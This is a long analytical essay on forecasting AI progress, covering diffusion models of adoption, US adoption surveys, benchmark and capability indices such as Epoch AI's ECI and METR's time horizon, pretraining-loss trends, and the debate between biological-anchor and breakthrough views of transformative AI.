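Fitted diffusion curves often put the ceiling just above the latest figure, and such estimates are suspect. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van Den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial data from the Bass model, so they knew the true ceiling, and then fitted the model to the early part of the data. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient, q, 30% too high. In data on twelve real innovations, each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%.

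If the logistic estimate for ChatGPT were 20% too low, the true ceiling would be about 1.8 billion. More complicated models don't easily fix this. When Van Den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates shifted even more as new data arrived. They concluded that the problem made long-term forecasts "problematic".

Diffusion curves have given mixed results when tested on later data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted several models to 33 quarters of data on home solar panels and used them to forecast the next five. The Bass model's average error was 47%, against 16% for a model of individual households' decisions. The paper attributes the Bass model's error to the early stage of the market, when the S-shape had not yet appeared. The fitted values of p and q imply that new adoptions would peak after about 96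 quarters, so the data covered only about a third of that period.

The logistic curve did better in *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018), which used earlier data to forecast the number of accelerators from 2007 to 2014. The logistic curve's average error was 12%, compared with 16% for an exponential trend and 25% for a straight line. The study assumed a range of ceilings instead of estimating one, and growth seemed to have already passed its steepest point.

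Another solar study, *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), estimated a ceiling of 118,600 installations when there were already 112,086, and concluded that the market was close to saturation. This conclusion is more credible than the one about ChatGPT because the data ran for more than a year past the estimated midpoint, but only later data can show whether the estimated ceiling was correct.

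Diffusion curves may still be better than the alternatives, even if their forecasts are far off. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a review of this literature, found that no single curve is best for every product, but forecasts using a fixed ceiling estimated from data are hard to beat.

Forecasters can also use data from similar products. Langrené and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that start with values of p and q from earlier products and adjust them as sales figures arrive. For AI, the forecast depends on whether the forecaster chooses smartphones, office software or electricity as the comparison.

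### What counts as adoption

A person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who works with AI all day can both count as users. A company can count as an adopter if one employee uses AI to write advertisements. The main measures of adoption therefore give very different results.

The best regular source on AI use by individuals in the United States is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results. The payments company Ramp counts how many of the businesses in its data pay for AI, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this figure with the others.

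| Measure in the United States | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 60.8% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
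| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Working time saved by generative AI | 2.1% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

The two business figures differ partly because their samples differ. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only businesses whose transactions Ramp can see. International surveys give higher figures. Benaich reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours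 a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

Changes in survey wording can create a false trend. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Census figure for AI adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Anyone who fitted a single curve through that change would mistake the effect of the new wording for faster adoption.

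The same survey has also produced a false plateau. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show AI use falling from about 14% to 12% among firms with at least 250 employees. With a broader question, the survey showed use by these firms rising from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Later that month the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

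### Work hours in 2030

The share of work hours that AI assists is a better guide to economic effects than the number of users, but it is harder to measure. In its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 339 experts and a sample of the public to forecast this share. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts also gave a figure that they thought the share had a 75% chance of exceeding, and the median was 9%.

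The starting point was uncertain. Respondents saw a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast was nine times the baseline they saw but about four times the revised midpoint. Their forecast might have been different if they had seen the higher figure.

Recent data do not settle which forecast is closer. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a share of 6.3% in May 2026, but the August figure from the same survey was 5.3%. If growth from November 2024 to May 2026 continued, the share would reach about 23% by the end of 2030, above the experts' forecast. Using August as the endpoint instead gives about 10%, close to the public's forecast.

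The share of workers using generative AI also fell over those three months, from 45.2% to 40.5%. If each survey included about 3,000 workers, random sampling alone would rarely produce a change of more than 2.5 points. Some people may have stopped using AI, or the survey may have reached a different mix of workers.

### Will institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think reform could reduce such bottlenecks, so their argument doesn't imply a fixed speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues for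 slow diffusion and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

People who expect faster change point to how quickly AI has spread. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. The comparison favours AI, because an office had to buy a computer for each worker, while a chatbot runs on devices that people already own. But that advantage is also a reason to expect AI to keep spreading faster than earlier technologies.

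The two sides are partly describing different measures of adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. The two sides disagree about whether deep use will soon follow.

Bick and colleagues offer some support for the institutional argument. They compared actual use with published scores of how suitable each occupation is for AI. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use, depending on the score, and should have explained more if technical ability alone determined how fast AI spreads. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with more control over their own work used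 it more.

Health care is heavily regulated, yet Kent Applied's chart shows that 27.6% of health and social care businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses. But the survey counts AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to draft letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Regulation could still delay the most important uses.

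Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle whether adoption will take years or decades, because people on both sides can accept the same forecast of those abilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, they expected annual economic growth of only around 4%.

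### When the product keeps changing

The standard Bass model assumes that the ceiling is fixed and that adopters never leave, and neither assumption suits AI well. Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which users quit at a constant rate. If the imitation coefficient q is 0.4 and a tenth of users leave each year, a logistic curve levels off at 75% of the potential market, where new users only replace those who leave. A plateau in weekly users could therefore mean that the company has reached everyone it can, or that it is losing users as fast as it gains them.

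Another version lets price changes speed up or slow down adoption. The ceiling stays fixed, so the model cannot represent people who would use AI only at a lower price.

The Norton–Bass model handles successive generations of a product. Each generation has its own curve, draws users away from the previous one, and adds some people whom the earlier product would never have attracted. If every user counts once, the total number of users is:

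m₁F₁ + m₂F₂

Here m₁ is the potential market for the first generation, and m₂ is the number of extra people the second could attract. Suppose a chatbot has reached 80% of a potential 1.5 billion users. A new generation that can carry out tasks by itself adds 1 billion potential users, and half of its market has adopted it. The total is now 1.7 billion users, 1.1 billion of them on the new generation. A forecaster who had correctly estimated the first generation's ceiling at 1.5 billion, but treated it as the limit on all users, would already have forecast too few.

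Forecasters have to estimate m₂, the number of extra people the new product will attract, before that product exists, but past sales of the old generation contain no information about that number. For AI, it depends on what future models can do, how much they cost and whether people trust them.

Frequent changes also make old data less relevant. If the ChatGPT of 2023 was too different from today's to count as the same product, a forecaster might ignore the 2023 user figure. A logistic curve with any ceiling above 1.2 billion can again fit the two remaining figures. With a ceiling of 4 billion, the curve predicts 3.2 billion users in September 2030, more than twice the prediction of the logistic curve through all three figures. If the forecaster keeps the 2023 figure, it is strong evidence against that ceiling, because the 4 billion curve implies about 320 million users in November 2023,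 three times the number OpenAI reported.

Use can also keep growing after the number of users levels off. If the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 5% to 20% with no new users, use would quadruple while the adoption curve stayed flat. Each of those hours could also use more computing power, because an AI system that works alone for an hour can do far more computation than one that answers a few questions. Revenue may therefore grow very differently from the number of users. Forecasters have badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

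## Are benchmark scores and capability milestones trends or events?

Researchers can't count ability the way they can count chips, dollars or users, so they estimate it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. On a single benchmark, the best models' scores usually stay near zero for a time, climb quickly and then level off near 100%. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, because it can no longer separate good models from better ones. The curve has the same S shape as a diffusion curve, but here the shape arises because a test reveals little about abilities far above or below its difficulty.

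### How steady progress can look sudden

Epoch AI's *Methodology* links a model's ability to its expected score with a logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

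For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Suppose the best model's ability rises by exactly 14 points every year:

| Year | Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 131.4 | 5% |
| 3 | 145.4 | 50% |
| 4 | 159.4 | 95% |
| 5 | 173.4 | 99.7% |

Someone who saw only the scores would think almost nothing happened until the second year and a breakthrough came in the third. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain would have predicted about 10% for year 3. One who extended the next year's gain would have been right about year 4 but would have predicted an impossible 140% for year 5.

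The solution is to convert scores into abilities, extrapolate the abilities, and convert the results back into scores. This works best in the middle of the curve. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 51% implies a gain of only 0.2 points of ability. A rise from 1% to 2% implies a gain of 3.3 points, nearly three months' progress at this rate, but on a test of 100 questions that rise could come from one lucky answer. If every model scores zero, a forecaster can't tell whether the best one is slightly too weak or far too weak.

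The slope also affects how quickly scores rise. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model's ability must rise about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, the same gain takes 13 points. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an even faster rise, in which the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty within six months. Results from one game can't show whether ability jumped or rose steadily through the steep part of the curve.

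### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Researchers have to combine several benchmarks to follow progress for longer than any one of them stays useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method depends on different benchmarks having some models in common. If an old model was scored on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the other two. A computer then searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

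The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose the scale. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this approach, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a straight-line trend over time would be an empirical finding.

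In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI, which gives each model a range of plausible abilities. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this as a better-justified way to express uncertainty and compare models. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

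The new Bayesian version of Epoch AI's ECI cannot use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. Saturated benchmarks could therefore distort the best models' ECI scores.

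New benchmarks have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest ones are too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. If an estimate is 7 points too high and ability rises by 14 points a year, models will master the benchmark six months earlier than expected.

A single number also doesn't show how a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and often worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its field, so forecasting the index is a poor way to predict the best performance on any one task.

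### The break of September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

If the index had existed in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 points, a forecaster assuming growth of 6 points a year would have expected about 144 by November 2026. The frontier passed that level in March 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The faster trend was also too low, since adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's score gives about 167 for that month.

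The rate of progress since 2024 has been steady enough to be useful for forecasting, although Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single leading model's score can span about six months of progress. The interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 159 to 166.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures and comparing their errors in predicting the next six months of results. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Performance jumped immediately with reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast.

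The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check. Several accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test is stronger evidence for a break than for any particular growth rate.

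The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. If this is right, the pace of frontier progress has changed partly because companies adopted similar methods at different times. A forecaster could then learn more from each company's own trend than from the overall record, though each trend would have fewer data points.

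### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time the task took people. The curve can be written as:

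P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete half of the tasks that take experts two hours. The model may take much more or less than two hours to finish them.

Setting P to 0.8 in the same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 80% horizon would be about 72 minutes if b were 1, but only about 29 minutes if b were 0.6. The 80% figure matters more to users who can't easily check the work or can't tolerate a failure.

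METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, based on models released since 2019. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for the period since 2023. The change comes partly from the shorter period and partly from the new tasks. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year at the old rate and by a factor of 7 at the new one. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon a year later would be about 16 hours at the old rate and 33 hours at the new one.

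Measuring horizons that long is difficult because each new task can occupy an expert for days. If a model completes three out of five very long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were "getting harder to measure".

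Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often cite the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many office workers, although the chart's tasks are in software engineering. Automatic tests can also overstate how useful AI's work is. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

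Another objection, which Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability*, is that no existing measure of ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from one minute to two minutes covers the same distance as an increase from one month to two months, but nobody has shown that these are equal improvements. Ho and colleagues found that linear growth on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, with a fairly close fit (R² = 0.85). Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

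Changing the units cannot change the order in which models reached a given level, or the dates when they did, so forecasts of those dates can be tested on any scale. A single change of scale also could not remove both of the accelerations that nostalgebraist describes, one in OpenAI's record and one in Anthropic's, because they happened at different ECI scores.

### The break in pretraining loss

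Developers also measure pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on test questions. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the actual next token in a text, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 and proposed it as a shared basis for safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

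In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Forecasts depend heavily on the cause of the fast decline. AI may be speeding up the research that improves AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) prefers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years' research at once. If so, the fast decline should end when the backlog of research runs out.

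OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five months at the recent rate, or in more than three years at the old rate. If gw is right, the average decline since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, may be a better guide, and it gives about 14 months. All three forecasts use the same series and differ only in which past period sets the rate.

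The break could also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for changes in how models divide text into tokens, but he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss for 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web pages and other material. His main result hardly changed with the text used, which gives some reassurance about the choice of text.

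That result also shows how much progress pretraining loss leaves out. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the growth rate of the best downloadable models. The gains came from later training and from letting models work longer on each problem. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss record in reply to OpenAI's, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

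The trends in the two measures therefore broke at different times. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the ECI rose from 126 to 153 between those models, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. Two breaks within 17 months also suggest that a forecast more than a year or two ahead should allow for another break.

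### Why milestones are harder to forecast than scores

A milestone turns a score into a yes-or-no question and adds new sources of uncertainty. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, which was just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about progress because that year's problems were unusual.

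Forecasters who correctly judged an AI's ability could still have been wrong about whether it would win gold at the 2025 olympiad, because they couldn't know which problems the organisers would choose. An olympiad normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the problems for difficulty. In 2025 he rated five of them between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50, one of only three so difficult since 2000. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. An AI that could solve everything up to 30 and nothing harder would have won gold in 2025. With the usual two hard problems, it would have solved four and might have missed gold.

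Reliability matters more for a medal than for an average score. Suppose an AI has to solve five particular problems and has the same independent chance of solving each. If that chance is 80%, it solves all five 33% of the time, and if it is 95%, 77% of the time. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a model improving by 14 points a year would go from 80% to 95% in about six months. Epoch AI considers this reliability the real achievement of the 2025 models, since they could submit only one answer to each problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

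The exact wording of a question can reverse its answer. "Will an AI solve five problems?" resolved yes in July 2025. In a test of models released before the contest, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only one problem, even with four attempts at each. But a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, got a gold-medal performance from the same model by adding software to organise its work. A forecaster would have needed to know whether the question allowed unreleased models, repeated attempts and outside software.

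Reaching a milestone also requires someone to attempt it. The IMO takes place once a year, so a company whose model becomes good enough in August must wait until the following July. A company may also decide that a contest isn't worth the computing cost, or keep a success secret. None of these delays would appear in a trend of model ability.

When no test measures an achievement, forecasters may not know what level of ability it requires. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which pretraining loss. Without such a prediction, forecasters could not have worked out the date of OpenAI's mathematical results even from a perfect forecast of the loss.

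### Which capability questions are trend-like?

The highest ECI score a year from now is close to the trend-like end of the spectrum. Extrapolating from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 to the end of 2027 gives 181 at the rate of progress before reasoning models, 190 at the rate since, and 193 at the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites from a newer Epoch AI estimate. If Claude Fable 5.2 was an unusually good model and the frontier returns to the trend line from o1-mini, the score will be 183. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that the record will pass 180, but whether it will pass 190 is close to a coin toss.

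Other capability questions depend on how much the measure can still show:

| Question | Kind | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What will the highest ECI score be in a year? | Trend-like | Many benchmarks, and a steady rate since 2024 |
| What will the best score be next year on a benchmark where it is now 40%? | Trend-like | Scores in the middle of the curve reveal ability well |
| What will the longest 50% time horizon be in two years? | Between | Clear growth, but too few long tasks |
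| What will OpenAI's pretraining loss be in a year? | Between | One company, and a recent break with a disputed cause |
| When will a model first do well on a benchmark where all models score zero? | Event-like | No information about how far away success is |
| Will an AI win a particular contest that is just within reach? | Event-like | Luck, rules and the decision to enter |
| When will AI first solve a particular famous open problem? | Event-like | Nobody knows what ability it needs |

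A contest is event-like only for a limited time. If the AI that must solve five problems has a chance on each that follows a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, its chance of solving all five would rise from 10% to 90% in about 13 months at 14 points a year. At 6 points a year, the rise would take more than two and a half years. A forecaster can confidently answer no before that period and yes after it, provided that somebody enters an AI and the rules stay the same.

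## Will transformative AI arrive by crossing a trend line or by a breakthrough?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it will arrive once computing power passes some level, forecasters can estimate the date much as they would estimate when chip performance will double. But they can only estimate its probability if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

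### Biological anchors

The best-known trend-crossing forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It has five steps:

1. **Compute needed.** Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology as "anchors". A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the lowest anchor is around 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is an estimate of all the computation in the evolution of brains. She gave most weight to values in between.
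2. **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years.
3. **Price.** The compute that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years.
4. **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest economy.
5. **Date.** Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when spending multiplied by compute per dollar is at least the compute needed.

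Because the compute needed is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, the result is a range of dates. Cotra's median was about 2052.

Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending held up well. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy four times as much in 2025. At that price, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the amount used to train Grok 4.

Algorithmic efficiency was the input that went most wrong. Cotra had only one study to work from, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress than that. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites a 2022 estimate of nine months for the same task. The table shows how much this matters if a transformative model would have needed 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods:

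| Assumptions | Year it becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 2.5 years, as in Cotra's report | 2042 |
| It halves every 16 months | 2038 |
| It halves every nine months | 2033 |
| It halves every nine months, and training compute grows fivefold a year from 2025 | 2030 |

Uncertainty about the brain matters less when growth is faster. If the model needed a thousand times more compute, the date in the first row would be at least eight years later, while the date in the last row would be less than three years later, provided chip supply could keep up.

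The nine-month figure may be too fast for AI in general. Epoch AI warns that measuring a single task tends to overstate general progress, because some improvements help only with that task. The model also had other adjustable parts, and Cotra's 2022 move to a median of 2040 did not come only from raising the rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. So far, forecasters can score only the model's inputs, not the date it predicts.

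### The case for a trend crossing

Epoch AI's framework keeps Cotra's emphasis on compute and gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. It defines transformative AI in economic terms. Once AI can do most important tasks, economic growth should rise at least tenfold, because developers can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children.

The framework treats compute as the main driver even of better algorithms, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and some methods work only at large scale. Data should be less of a limit, because the text developers need grows only as the square root of compute if they divide compute efficiently between larger models and more text.

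According to the framework, the economic effects of AI should also change more smoothly than its individual abilities. A model may suddenly learn a narrow skill, such as working out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. But most valuable work combines many skills, and average scores over broad collections of tasks have risen steadily with scale. Separate surprises cancel out in the average, which is also why total chip sales are easier to forecast than one company's.

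Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes it somewhat less. Companies will use that version and invest in improving it, so the final step will start from an economy that AI has already changed. He turned this argument into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained.

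His argument is weaker for neglected fields, because one well-funded team can jump ahead when few people have looked for improvements. In a field where thousands of people are already looking, they have probably found the easy ones.

### The case for a breakthrough

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Cotra's report in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He accepts that computing power grows fairly predictably but denies that anyone can use a particular amount of it to predict when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's total is no guide to what a machine needs. The amount needed depends on the method, and a new method can change it by a factor that nobody could have predicted from the old trend.

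He argues that earlier anchors failed for this reason. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2010. The hardware arrived on time, but human-level AI did not come with it. The record is more mixed than the essay's title suggests, though. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil used a similar method to predict human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson instead asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years, extrapolated their answers and estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil's date now looks much more plausible than Hanson's.

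Erdil agrees that extrapolating present abilities is a poor way to predict new ones. A 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers had spelled out in rules, and deep learning soon proved this assumption wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that forecasters should judge other tasks by their inherent difficulty.

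Erdil estimates the chance of a breakthrough from the compute used to search for it. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ FLOP so far, 15 orders of magnitude remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them. If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up in each of the 15, the chance of finding it by then is 20%, which he halves to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks 10% is too low, since developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The calculation doesn't need a record of similar events, but its result depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood.

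Cotra's forecast was wrong about methods but held up on hardware, which gives some support to Yudkowsky. But much of the error was in estimating the speed of ordinary improvement, which researchers could measure better once they had more data.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its 2020 update by Katja Grace covered 37 trends, including the span of bridges and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. If a record had been rising by 2 metres a year and then rose by 200 metres in one step, the jump would be worth 100 years.

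AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at a far higher temperature than any before it.

Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. These numbers probably overstate how often, because the group looked especially at technologies where people suspected a jump. Several of the ten jumps set records that few people were competing for, which fits Christiano's point about neglected fields. But nuclear weapons had enormous effects, which is a reason not to rely on that point.

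AI has had no jump of this size on the ECI. Progress before reasoning models was typically 6 points a year, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 60 points. The best score rose by only 44 points over more than two years, from June 2024 to November 2026. By this definition, reasoning models mainly increased the rate of progress.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of late 2021 looking for a forecast they disagreed on that would resolve soon. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Google's and OpenAI's models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

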